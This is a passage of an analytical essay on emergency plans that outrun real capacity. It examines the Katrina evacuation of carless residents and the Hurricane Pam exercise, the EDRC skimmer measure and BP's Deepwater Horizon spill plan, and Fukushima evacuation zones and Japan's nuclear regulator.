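On the Saturday and Sunday before landfall, the transit authority offered to help. Matthews turned the offer down because he had no shelters outside the city to send the buses to. Instead, 20 buses took people to the Superdome, a covered stadium in central New Orleans that the city had opened as a "refuge of last resort". Mayor Ray Nagin recalled having trouble finding drivers even for those.

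Nagin's staff spent nearly 24 hours on a mandatory evacuation order, mostly deciding whom to exempt, and he issued it on Sunday morning, less than a day before landfall. Governor Kathleen Blanco did not ask Washington for buses, and FEMA did not offer any. At noon on Sunday, FEMA's director asked a state official whether Louisiana had any unmet needs, and the official said no.

More than 70,000 people stayed in the city. Ebbert said most had chosen to, and some certainly had. A state lawyer told the House committee that about 250,000 vehicles were left in New Orleans. This is weaker evidence of choice than it seems, because a family with two cars may leave one behind, and by the end of the month some people had no money for gasoline. The 10,000 to 15,000 people who went to the Superdome before the storm had left home once they had somewhere to go. As the Senate committee suggested in *Post-Landfall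 Evacuation*, many of them might have left the city if anyone had offered to take them.

### Hurricane Pam

A year before Katrina, officials rehearsed for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. Federal and state planners had wanted a plan for such a storm since 1999, but FEMA did not fund its development until 2004. The organizers had only about six weeks to prepare, too little time to write a plan and then test it. So they decided to hold the exercise first, using an invented storm called Hurricane Pam, and to write the plan from what the participants worked out.

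In April 2004 FEMA officials judged the proposal too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies and plans had already covered that subject, according to its chapter *Hurricane Pam*. When Hurricane Ivan threatened the city soon afterward, the existing plan served even people with cars poorly.

More than 300 people met in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004 to plan for a hurricane scenario set by the contractor, IEM. The scenario was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-step scale, with 20 inches of rain and 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. They planned the response by topic, including search and rescue, shelter, medical care and debris. IEM's president later compared the forecast with Katrina in testimony to the Senate (Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*). The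 table gives some of those figures. Its count of deaths from Katrina is from a later and more careful study, Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard (2008), in *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005*.

| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| People displaced | 1.1 million in Louisiana | About 1 million on the Gulf Coast |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
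| Customers or residents without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | At least 971 |

Most of these forecasts were close, but the forecast number of deaths was far too high, so Pam's designers had not underestimated the danger. The larger evacuation before Katrina explains only part of the error. Of the about 1.9 million people in the region, some 1.2 million remained in danger in Pam, compared with between 190,000 and 380,000 in Katrina. Pam therefore had three to six times as many people in danger, but about 60 times as many deaths. Katrina also moved faster than Pam, which gave it less time to build up a surge.

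A follow-up session planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Participants did not discuss transportation until late July 2005. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall, to carry survivors away after the storm. A FEMA official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The participants considered their transportation planning "less than 10% done". IEM hurriedly delivered a draft to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall in Louisiana.

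Parts of the Pam plan did help. Rescue crews followed its "lily pad" method, in which boats and helicopters drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more. Other vehicles then take the survivors to medical staging sites. Two of the three sites chosen during Pam opened, and Beriwal reported that almost 100,000 people passed through two such sites. Beriwal had an interest in praising the exercise, but the Senate committee also found the drafts useful. Her suggestion that Pam contributed to the large evacuation before the storm is less convincing, because the organizers had cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise and the new highway plan was a response to Hurricane Ivan.

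Rescue crews left people on overpasses and dry patches of ground, called lily pads, which also depended on vehicles that had not arrived. Some people waited there for days without food or water.

### Waiting for buses

Officials at every level knew that out-of-town buses would need at least 72 hours to reach New Orleans. Blanco asked FEMA for 500 buses on Monday, the day of landfall. FEMA did not pass an order to the Department of Transportation until 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday, and it asked for only 455. Buses began reaching the Superdome in large numbers on Thursday. By then the building had lost electricity and plumbing, and about 23,000 people were inside or around it.

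At 40 passengers each, the 600 buses called for at the July workshop could have carried 24,000 people in one trip, enough to empty the Superdome but not to also collect the 19,000 people at the convention center or the thousands on the highways. As many as 200 transit buses were also parked on high ground at a wharf inside the city, and the road to them stayed open. The transit authority never told city officials this, and they believed the buses had flooded. No government tried to send drivers there until Thursday.

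Less than a month later, Hurricane Rita approached the same coast. Four days before landfall, FEMA ordered 650 buses to wait outside New Orleans. This is the best evidence that buses were available if the government was willing to order them early.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Nearly half of the people Katrina killed in Louisiana were 75 or older. Brunkard and colleagues knew where 877 of the victims had died or been found. Of these, 36 percent were in homes, 22 percent in hospitals and 12 percent in nursing homes.

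*At Nursing Home, Katrina Dealt Only the First Blow* reports that only 21 of about 60 affected nursing homes evacuated before the storm. At the Chateau Living Center in suburban Kenner, only three of the eight expected buses came, according to a Houston Chronicle story quoted by a blogger in *Only 1/3 of nursing home patients evacuated before Katrina hit* (2005). The manager, Bob Bates, had to choose which 120 of his 370 residents would leave. He found buses for the others three days after the storm, and by the time the last one left, 13 people had died.

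Staying could be a reasonable decision. A long, hot bus ride can kill a frail person, as it had during Hurricane Ivan, and the city's evacuation order exempted hospital patients. But staying was safe only if the building had power and someone could reach it after the storm. Participants in the Pam exercise had foreseen that hospitals would lose their generators but had not worked out how to get the patients out.

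Another hazard was that nursing homes shared a bus company. After Katrina, officials in Clay County, Florida, discovered that every nursing home in the county relied on the same transportation provider, and told each home to find a second one. The river towns that all hired the same fifty buses had the same problem.

### Plans that met the guidance

The U.S. Department of Transportation reviewed 63 state, county and parish plans from the Gulf Coast, using 20 questions based on the federal guidance in force before the 2005 hurricane season. The plans generally followed that guidance, but it did not cover mass evacuation in a catastrophe. The reviewers assessed only the written plans, not how well they were carried out.

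Some of the ratings seem inconsistent with what happened in Louisiana. The reviewers rated the plans "effective" both at ensuring that vehicles and drivers would be available and at providing for people in hospitals and nursing homes. They rated the treatment of contraflow only "marginally effective", partly because local plans seldom mentioned the state's arrangements. The ratings show how little a reader could learn from the plans' text about which parts would work, although they are averages across five states and so do not show that the reviewers misjudged Louisiana's plans.

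Most of the plans did not even estimate how many people would need a ride. New Orleans had an estimate, but it had no draft evacuation order, a precaution that would have taken little effort. Palm Beach County, Florida, kept a draft order ready, with blanks for an official to fill in.

The five questions from the first section separate the city's two sets of arrangements much more clearly.

| Question | People who could drive | People who could not |
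|---|---|---|
| Has anyone done it at this scale? | Louisiana had tried, with long delays, for Ivan | No |
| Do the people and equipment exist? | Residents' own cars, and police in two states | 372 buses, about 100 willing drivers, no signed agreements |
| Do the assumptions include bad conditions? | Bottlenecks and disputes over who leaves first | Pam's forecast did, but preparations at the Superdome did not allow for days of flooding |
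| Have exercises or failures changed the plan? | Officials rewrote it within seven months of Ivan | Officials reported the driver shortage in July 2005 and left it unsolved |
| Can people act without negotiating? | Parishes and states had agreed beforehand | The transit authority and the school board did not answer to the city |

The highway plan was probably easier to fix. It used vehicles that residents already owned and roads that the police already controlled, so fixing it required agreement more than money. Everyone stuck in traffic during Ivan had also seen its faults. Ivan turned away from New Orleans, so the people left behind that year came to little harm, and the lack of a plan for them was easier to ignore.

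The city's promise of "special arrangements" fits Clarke's definition of a fantasy document, because nobody had a tested way to keep it. His explanation of how such documents arise fits less well, because officials in New Orleans did not convince themselves that they could control the disaster. In a funding request for fiscal year 2006, the city wrote that even under the best conditions an evacuation would "leave 150,000 people in harm's way". Planners knew roughly how deep the water would be and how many people would be stranded, and they knew they had too few drivers, but nobody with authority committed the money, vehicles and staff.

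Some evidence supports Clarke's claim that these documents make organizations less careful. Bradberry assumed that the National Guard would provide the buses, though he had signed a plan assigning that job to his own department. A federal official at the July workshop sensed that state and local participants were relying on the federal government to fix everything. The organizers of Pam dropped pre-landfall evacuation from the exercise partly because written plans for it already existed. Guillén found no example in *Mission Improbable* of somebody giving up a precaution because a plan seemed to make it unnecessary, and the organizers' decision comes close to being one. But they were also short of money and might have cut the topic anyway.

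### Gustav

Soon after Katrina, New Orleans began work on a new evacuation plan for people without cars. One of its aims, according to Domestic Preparedness, was to make leaving more attractive than staying. The state now required nursing homes to have transportation contracts and a place to evacuate to. Hurricane Gustav, which made landfall on 1 September 2008, was the first real test.

Three days before Hurricane Gustav made landfall in 2008, city buses began collecting people from 17 pickup points, according to Pacific Standard's *Mass Evacuation Worked in Rehearsal, But …*. The buses took them to the main railroad station, where long-distance buses and trains were waiting. One Amtrak train left for Memphis with 1,024 passengers, according to a news report on the website of the railroad union BLET. *City Assisted Evacuation from Hurricane Gustav* (2008), a letter written from City Hall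 by someone working on the evacuation, says the city moved about 18,000 people this way. About 1.9 million people left coastal Louisiana, and state police heard that only about 10,000 remained in New Orleans, according to a news report quoted in Berg's *Louisianans Flee Coast As Hurricane Hits Land* (2008).

Passengers learned where they were going only as they boarded. A grassroots project of the New Orleans Workers' Center for Racial Justice concluded that the authorities had not treated evacuees with respect and dignity. Kiefer, Jenkins and Laska (2009) found in *City-Assisted Evacuation Plan Participant Survey Report* that most participants nevertheless considered the program successful. Nursing-home officials told McKnight's, a trade publication, that the new rules had made evacuation easier, though authorities reported three deaths connected with moving people from health facilities.

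Gustav tested the evacuation plan less severely than a storm like Katrina would have. New Orleans had fewer residents than before Katrina, and 18,000 passengers is less than a fifth of the number who had needed a ride in 2005. The storm also came ashore 90 miles to the southwest and largely spared the city, so nobody had to rescue the people who stayed. Memories of Katrina surely persuaded many residents to leave, and a city without them could not count on the same response. But the 18,000 passengers did get out, on vehicles that officials had arranged beforehand, and they had somewhere to go. Few other places could have done the same. Pacific Standard reported that governments far from the Gulf Coast often had plans for local emergencies but none for moving large numbers of people out of a whole region.

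## Deepwater Horizon and the measurement of spill response capacity, 1990 to 2026

The number of buses New Orleans owned did not show how many people the city could move, and American regulators have had a similar problem with oil skimmers. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required oil companies to plan for a worst-case discharge, the largest spill that a ship or facility could cause. Regulators then needed a way to decide whether a company had enough equipment. The Deepwater Horizon spill showed in 2010 that the measure they chose could be badly misleading, but it was still in the federal rules in early 2026.

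### Counting pumps

Planners calculate a skimmer's effective daily recovery capacity, or EDRC, by multiplying the manufacturer's hourly intake rating by 24 hours and then by 20 percent. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counts as 4,800 barrels a day. The 20 percent is meant to allow for darkness, waves, temperature and oil that has thickened or mixed with water, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities*.

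Regulators compared the total effective daily recovery capacity (EDRC) of all the skimmers in a plan with the worst-case discharge. *How Much is Enough?*, by John Caplis, explained that the usual standard became one barrel of EDRC for each barrel that could spill. Caplis worked for the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulated offshore drilling safety.

EDRC was the first attempt to quantify recovery equipment after the Exxon Valdez spill, according to BSEE's *Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC) Project*. It had the advantages of being simple and making companies buy or hire skimmers. Any inspector can add up pump ratings, whereas Alaska's regulators had argued with Alyeska for years over recovery percentages that nobody could check.

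### How much oil a skimmer meets

A pump rating is how fast a skimmer can pump when it has plenty of oil. At sea, a vessel has to find the oil first. It usually tows floating boom that funnels the slick toward the skimmer, and it moves slowly, because oil escapes under the boom at higher speeds. The rate at which it meets oil is its speed times the width of the strip it sweeps times the thickness of the slick.

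Suppose a vessel moves at 0.75 knots, or 1,389 meters an hour, and sweeps a strip 20 meters wide. It covers 27,780 square meters in an hour. If the oil is 0.1 millimeter thick, the vessel encounters 2.8 cubic meters of it, or about 17 barrels. The table gives the volume for other thicknesses.

| Thickness of the slick | Oil met in an hour | Oil met in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 mm | 0.35 barrels | 8 barrels |
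| 0.025 mm | 4.4 barrels | 105 barrels |
| 0.1 mm | 17 barrels | 420 barrels |
| 1 mm | 175 barrels | 4,200 barrels |

With the skimmer that counts as 4,800 barrels a day, this vessel would encounter that much oil only if the slick were more than 1.1 millimeters thick everywhere, day and night. At 0.1 millimeter, it would encounter less than a tenth as much. A bigger pump would make no difference, because the pump is already idle most of the time.

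Fresh oil near the source of a spill can be thick enough that a skimmer's pump capacity affects how much it recovers. But slicks spread quickly and break into patches, so a skimmer that arrives a day late may meet far less oil than one there from the start. Both have the same EDRC. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the oil trade in Prince William Sound, urged planners to drop the measure and work on arriving sooner. EDRC also leaves out storage for recovered oil, and a lack of storage stopped the first skimmers at the Exxon Valdez spill.

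### BP's plan for the Gulf

BP last revised its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* for the Gulf of Mexico on 30 June 2009, less than ten months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The plan covered all of the company's Gulf operations and listed skimmers with a combined effective daily recovery capacity (EDRC) of 492,000 barrels. A Coast Guard review that Caplis cites put the worst case for BP's Macondo well at 162,000 barrels a day and the actual flow at closer to 65,000. The listed capacity was therefore about three times the worst case and more than seven times the actual flow.

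The plan contained enough information to cast doubt on BP's total of 492,000 barrels a day. Its table for estimating the size of a spill from the look of the slick gave a thickness of 0.002 millimeters for dark oil and no more than about 0.025 millimeters for light oils, and Macondo produced light oil. In a slick 0.025 millimeters thick, collecting that much oil each day would take about 4,700 vessels like the one in the example, working around the clock and missing nothing. Even at 0.1 millimeter it would take nearly 1,200. These figures are rough, since some vessels sweep a wider strip and some of the oil would be thicker, but BP's total would make sense only if the oil were much thicker almost everywhere.

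The plan's best-known mistake was listing walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the sensitive wildlife of the Gulf, where none of them live. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, members pointed out that three other oil companies' Gulf plans also listed walruses. The error would not have hurt the response, because nobody would have gone looking for walruses. But it suggests that the writers had copied material from plans for colder waters, and that neither the companies nor the government had read the result carefully. The Minerals Management Service, which at the time both leased offshore tracts and regulated drilling, had approved the plans.

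The most serious weakness in BP's plan was in stopping the flow. A blowout is an uncontrolled release from a well, and the main defense against one is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead. The plan had a short passage on source control, and its standard form for setting objectives divided the job into five steps: complete an emergency shutdown, fight any fire, make temporary repairs, transfer the product and carry out salvage. These steps suit a damaged ship or pipeline but are little help with a seabed well whose blowout preventer has failed. In 2010 BP had no device ready that had been tested for closing such a well in deep water.

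Much of the plan was more ordinary and useful, with instructions for tracking a slick from the air, telephone numbers for government agencies, and forms for reporting a spill. But several posts in BP's response team were still marked "TBD", including the leader of the compensation claims unit.

### Eighty-seven days

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP about 40 miles off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 people, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed for 87 days from the well, nearly a mile below the surface.

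BP and the government assembled a much larger fleet than anyone had used on a spill before. More than 3,000 vessels worked on the spill at the peak, over 800 of them skimming vessels, according to Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues (2016) in *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis (Volume II)*, a study for BSEE. They put the spill at 4.2 million barrels, 16 times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill, and reported that oil reached 1,100 miles of shoreline.

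Skimmers recovered 3 to 4 percent of the oil, or 126,000 to 168,000 barrels. They averaged about 1,400 to 1,900 barrels a day while the well was flowing. BP's plan had listed a capacity at least 250 times that daily rate. Crews burned another 5 percent of the oil on the water.

Dispersants treated more of the oil. Aircraft sprayed 972,880 gallons of dispersant in 412 flights, dispersing an estimated 12 to 18 million gallons of oil, about 7 to 10 percent of the spill. Crews also injected about 770,000 gallons of dispersant at the wellhead. The federal government's final estimate of where the oil went, called the oil budget, attributed 16 percent to chemical dispersal by both methods, twice its first estimate. Dispersal leaves the oil in the sea but reduces how much reaches the shore.

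The oil budget also helps to settle Clarke's prediction, made during the spill, that BP would recover less than 20 percent of the oil. It counted 4.9 million barrels as leaving the well, with 3 percent skimmed and 17 percent captured at the wellhead and piped to ships. Clarke was clearly right about recovery from open water. Including the captured oil brings the total to about 20 percent, but most of that came from work on the well.

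In one respect, a Macondo-type spill should have been easier to skim than a tanker spill. The Exxon Valdez lost most of its oil in a few hours, while Macondo released fresh oil every day for three months, so crews had time to bring in equipment and learn where to put it. They also had far more skimmers than anyone in Alaska had in 1989. Poor execution explains part of the result, since Buchholz and colleagues found that problems with aerial surveillance data made skimming less effective, but it can hardly explain a 250-fold gap.

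BP's plan was a fantasy document in Clarke's sense on its central promises, which were to recover the oil and control its source. Unlike Alyeska's plan, it relied on equipment that largely existed and arrived. Its claim about what that equipment could do was false, and federal rules had prescribed how BP should calculate it.

### Simulating the worst cases

BSEE later commissioned computer simulations of blowouts at nine hypothetical wells, six in the Gulf, one in the Pacific and two in the Arctic. For each well, the modelers ran 100 simulations with different weather and currents. They kept the one that oiled the longest stretch of coast, then tested combinations of skimming, burning, dispersants and capping against it. They modeled each Arctic well both early and late in the drilling season because of the ice.

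Caplis reported that skimmers removed between 5 and 56 percent of the oil, and less than 20 percent in most scenarios, even though the modelers gave the responders considerably more skimming capacity than the well's daily flow. The ratio of capacity to flow, which regulators had been checking, had no consistent relationship with how much oil the skimmers removed.

Weather mattered more, and the few very good results came from scenarios with steadily favorable conditions. In rougher seas the oil spread out or mixed with water, and within a few days it was often too thick and sticky to skim or disperse. Some of it was also out of reach from the beginning, since between 55 and 100 percent of the oil surfaced, sometimes more than 30 miles from the well.

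More skimmers generally meant more oil removed, though adding them helped less in bad weather. Adding dispersants almost always kept more oil off the surface and the beaches than adding a much larger number of skimmers did. The exact contribution of each method is less certain, because the modelers applied them in a fixed order, with burning first and dispersants last. They also chose the trajectory that oiled the most coast, which made the scenarios harder than average in at least that respect.

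Caplis, a regulator, wrote that when officials match skimmer capacity to the size of a spill, people who know little about oil spills may wrongly believe that the equipment will collect all the oil. In a large spill it almost never will. He thought it was time to "stop perpetuating false hopes and expectations". He believed that no stockpile would ever be big enough to recover all the oil, and that people should know some will reach the environment whatever the responders do.

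A federal official said publicly what the response could not do, and companies kept drilling. This is some evidence against Clarke's claim that organizations must pretend to control disasters they cannot control. But the official said it in a technical paper for spill specialists, well after the disaster, and the plans still had to include the old calculation.

### Capping the well

Crews stopped the flow of oil from the Macondo well in July 2010 with a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves. They attached it to the wellhead with the valves open so that oil could flow through, then closed them. They sealed the well permanently 66 days later by pumping in cement through a relief well, which reaches the original well underground.

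BP designed and built the cap that stopped the flow during the spill, after other methods had failed. A steel dome had clogged with icy crystals of gas and water, and heavy mud forced down the well had not overcome the pressure. If a suitable cap had been ready and had taken three weeks to install, the well would have released about 1 million barrels at its average rate instead of 4.2 million. That would have prevented about three-quarters of the damage, which no plausible number of extra skimmers could have done.

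Buchholz and colleagues used simulations to compare a response that had to wait for a relief well with one that also used a cap or another temporary method. Adding the temporary method cut the release by more than 40 percent in every scenario and by 94 percent in one. At the largest modeled well, it reduced the spill from 82 million barrels to 20 million, still nearly five times the size of the Deepwater Horizon spill.

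Those percentages depend heavily on how soon the modelers assumed the cap would be in place. If a well flows at a steady rate, stopping it in half the time halves the spill, and no simulation is needed to show that. The important question is whether crews could cap the well on schedule.

The industry improved most in its ability to cap a blown-out well on the seabed. Oil companies set up two organizations in the Gulf, the Marine Well Containment Company and the Helix Well Containment Group, which keep capping stacks ready on shore. Regulators began requiring deepwater drillers to show that they can get this equipment. In the summer of 2012, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement had Shell and the Marine Well Containment Company deploy a stack in a full-scale exercise. Crews moved it offshore, lowered it through nearly 7,000 feet of water onto a test wellhead and pressurized it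 to 10,000 pounds per square inch. Noble Energy did a similar exercise with the Helix group's stack in 2013.

The evidence for capping is therefore good on scale and equipment. Crews have capped one real blowout at full flow, and in exercises since then they have moved the ready-made equipment into place in deep water. The exercises were easier than a real blowout because no oil or gas was flowing from the test wellhead and no wrecked rig lay on top of it. Buchholz and colleagues listed what could delay a cap, including bad weather, a shortage of ships, government approvals, debris and dangerous fumes at the surface. They wanted companies to estimate a good and a bad timetable for each well, and to plan the rest of the response around the bad one. A cap also needs a sound well beneath it. In 2010, engineers worried that closing the valves might force oil out through the surrounding rock.

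### The rules in 2026

After the spill, BSEE developed a replacement for EDRC called estimated recovery system potential, which accounts for how much oil a whole system of boom, vessel, skimmer and storage can meet and hold. According to a table in the study by Buchholz and colleagues, the same skimming equipment in the Gulf could collect 3.4 million barrels a day by the old measure and about 650,000 by the new one. The old figure is equal to about four-fifths of the entire Deepwater Horizon spill. It is about five times the new figure, though the study's text has eight times.

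The new figure is more realistic but could mislead in the same way if regulators simply matched it to the size of a spill. BSEE offers it for comparing systems and warns against using it to predict performance. The National Research Council's *A Review of Genwest's Final Report on Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC)* (2013) recommended considering dispersants and burning alongside skimmers, so that a plan would cover a wider range of conditions.

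In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required companies to multiply the pump rating by 24 hours and 20 percent. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) included a proposal to update the rules for spill plans, which the agency had last substantially revised 28 years earlier. BSEE had invited Alaska Native corporations and tribal leaders to discuss that proposal in March 2023. Cost may partly explain the delay, because a company whose official capacity fell by four-fifths would have to hire more equipment unless regulators also lowered the requirement.

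The government has moved faster to loosen other rules. In February 2026, BSEE proposed changes to its rule on blowout preventers and well control. One change would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating an equipment failure, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

In August the Department of the Interior (2026) proposed revising the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, with comments due by 5 October. The existing 2016 rule requires a company to have a backup rig that could respond to a blowout, according to News From The States. The proposal would change the requirements for relief rigs, capping and containment equipment, and spill plans, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The department says the changes reflect better technology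 and experience, and that it could still impose extra conditions on a particular project. It has a reasonable case for flexibility if a company can show that another method would stop a well as quickly. But in the simulations, stopping the well early roughly halved the release in the Arctic, where ice and distance make every other method harder. Weaker requirements for the equipment that stops a well could therefore matter more than any change to the skimmer formula.

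After Deepwater Horizon, the government split the work of the Minerals Management Service so that the officials who leased offshore tracts would no longer also enforce safety. On 10 July 2026 it merged the safety bureau, BSEE, with the leasing bureau to form the Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmental groups said this reversed a key reform. The Interior Department expects the merger to strengthen oversight, and BSEE (2026) told tribal leaders that all existing regulations remained in force. The new agency therefore inherited the requirement for capping equipment and the 20 percent formula.

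## Fukushima and Japan's nuclear emergency plans, 1999 to 2026

Before 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as one American agency both leased and regulated offshore oil and gas tracts. NISA oversaw the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on the coast north of Tokyo. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of its emergency generators. Fuel melted in three reactors, and nearly 150,000 people left their homes.

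Two official inquiries examined the emergency plans as well as the reactors. NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission chartered by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident man-made. The government's committee was slower to assign blame, but it questioned the people who had written the plans. It published their answers in *V. Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report.

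### The safety myth

Japan's nuclear emergency law dates from 1999. That September, workers at a fuel plant run by the company JCO accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. The new law gave the national government more of the responsibility for nuclear emergencies, which had rested mainly with mayors and governors. It also set some triggers in advance, such as requiring a utility to notify the government if a reactor lost all its AC power for five minutes, according to *III. Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned* points out that the system broadly resembled the American one, with notification levels, planning zones and dose guidelines.

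Officials and utilities had told the towns that hosted reactors that a severe accident could not happen, a claim usually known in Japan as the "safety myth". This made the plants easier to accept, but it also made preparing for a severe accident awkward, because anyone who proposed a realistic drill had to explain why people needed to practice for something they had been told could not happen.

Between 2000 and 2006, Japan's national nuclear drills evacuated only people living one to three kilometers from a plant. The scenarios assumed that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, would hold, and that people would leave before any radiation escaped. An expert who had worked on the guidance told the government inquiry that the organizers scheduled the evacuation before the release because residents would not have agreed to leave after it. In 2010, three years after an earthquake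 damaged its own nuclear plant, Niigata Prefecture wanted to rehearse an accident caused by an earthquake. According to the parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, the nuclear regulator NISA advised that this would cause needless anxiety, and the prefecture rehearsed an accident during heavy snow instead.

Some officials admitted after the accident that they had known better. Haruki Madarame chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote guidance and advised the government. He told the Diet in 2012 that while safety standards abroad improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them (quoted in Kingston, *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*). NAIIC also found a more practical motive for avoiding new requirements, which could have interrupted the running of existing reactors and helped people suing to close them. The word "myth" may therefore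 suggest more sincere belief than there was.

### The wider zone that NISA refused

Japanese towns planned for evacuation within 8 to 10 kilometers of a reactor. The guidance called this distance generous because the planners had started from an accident worse than any they thought possible and added a margin. But they assumed that the containment would stay intact and leak only slowly, that only noble gases and iodine would escape, not solid particles such as cesium, and that one reactor would fail at a time. Other studies had already estimated that a severe accident could release enough radiation to require sheltering beyond 10 kilometers.

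In March 2006 the commission set up a working group to bring the guidance closer to new proposals from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These called for an inner zone of up to about 5 kilometers, which people would leave as soon as a reactor's fuel was in danger, and an outer zone of up to 30 kilometers, where they would be ready to shelter or leave. A circle with a radius of 30 kilometers has nine times the area of one with a radius of 10, so many more towns would have needed plans.

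In a letter that April, NISA asked the commission to halt the work because it could cause confusion and make people more anxious about nuclear safety, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*. The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) reports similar warnings of "social unrest" in emails the commission released. At a lunch in May, NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, told the commissioners not to "wake a sleeping child". One of his senior officials had just told colleagues that Japan's arrangements were far behind international standards. Hirose wanted to leave them alone for another ten years or so, according to a memo described in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones*.

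NISA's resistance is well documented, but it was not the only obstacle. The commission did not accept that the inner zone would frighten people, but it thought the zone would be useless until utilities had agreed on which plant conditions should trigger an evacuation, and the IAEA had not finished its guidance on that. The working group hardly discussed the outer zone, which would have mattered more in 2011. The commission's secretariat told the group that the existing zone had "sufficient leeway", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't nuclear commission failed to expand antidisaster zone in 2006*. The revised guidance said only that early evacuation could be effective in some circumstances.

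This episode is better evidence for Clarke's theory than anything in New Orleans, where officials knew they could not carry out their plan. NISA argued that a wider zone would make people think the existing measures were insufficient. It therefore opposed a precaution partly to protect the reassurance the existing plan provided, which is close to the kind of harm Guillén had asked Clarke to demonstrate.

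### The plan in March 2011

| Part of the plan | What planners had provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Reactors had to cope for about 30 minutes without AC power | The first damaged reactors got grid power back after nine days |
| Command | Officials would meet at an off-site center 5 km from the plant | Staff abandoned it on 15 March |
| Forecasts | The SPEEDI computer system would predict doses from reactor data | The data never arrived, and the government published its first results on 23 March |
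| Evacuation | A zone of 8 to 10 km | Orders for 3, 10 and then 20 km within 21 hours |
| Public information | Authorities would alert residents | About 20% of people in the host town knew of the accident when the first national order came |

The safety commission's design guidance said that nobody needed to consider a long power failure, because workers could be expected to repair the lines or the generators quickly. Before a review endorsed this position in 1993, officials asked the utilities to explain in writing why it was enough to consider a 30-minute failure. Kansai Electric answered that it could not firmly establish a basis for the figure. TEPCO answered that the figure was acceptable as long as safety margins did not shrink, and the review's report used very similar wording. The government inquiry called it inappropriate for a regulator to have companies supply its reasoning. The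 reviewers never discussed whether an outside event, such as an earthquake, might cause the power failure.

TEPCO had gone well beyond the rule, since it expected the Daiichi batteries to last at least eight hours. But the tsunami also flooded the batteries at Units 1 and 2. The Unit 3 batteries survived, and the operators made them last more than a day.

The 1999 system relied on the off-site center, where national, prefectural and town officials were to meet and make most of the practical decisions. The law's drafters expected the best information to be near the accident. The center had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, although another ministry had pointed this out in 2009. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA in 2012, attributed the center's failure to blocked transport, dead telephone lines, a lack of supplies and rising radiation. Each of these is a likely result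 of a large earthquake or a reactor accident. By the time the staff moved to the prefectural office in Fukushima City, about 60 kilometers away, the prime minister's office in Tokyo was making the important decisions.

SPEEDI used weather forecasts, terrain and data on a reactor's releases to predict where radiation would go. When the plant lost power, it stopped sending data. Operators ran the system anyway with an assumed release of one unit an hour, which could show the likely direction of a plume but not its strength. Officials did not pass the results on to the towns. Thousands of people from Namie had meanwhile gone to the town's Tsushima district, to the northwest, and on 15 March wind and rain left heavy contamination there.

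The two inquiries disagreed about how much this mattered. The government committee thought the forecasts could have helped towns choose a safer direction for evacuation, but NAIIC thought they were too unreliable for setting evacuation zones without data from the reactors. NAIIC's view seems sounder for the first few days, because the wind kept changing and nobody knew when the next release would come. Officials no longer needed a forecast after the evening of 15 March, when a monitoring team measured very high radiation about 20 kilometers northwest of the plant. But the government did not tell the people of Iitate, a village further out in the same direction, to leave until 22 April.

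Many families moved several times because the evacuation zones kept widening. On 15 March the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometers away to stay indoors, and it kept them there for weeks while supplies ran short. According to NAIIC, most residents within ten kilometers learned of the accident only from the evacuation order at 5:44 a.m. on 12 March, more than 12 hours after TEPCO had reported an emergency. The Asahi Shimbun suggested that if Japan had adopted the IAEA's zones in 2006, everyone within 30 kilometers would have left or gone indoors on the first day. That is optimistic, since the towns would still have had to reach residents without working telephones. But the towns would have had more than four years to prepare, whereas in 2011 most of those beyond ten kilometers had no nuclear plan.

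### Hospitals and care homes

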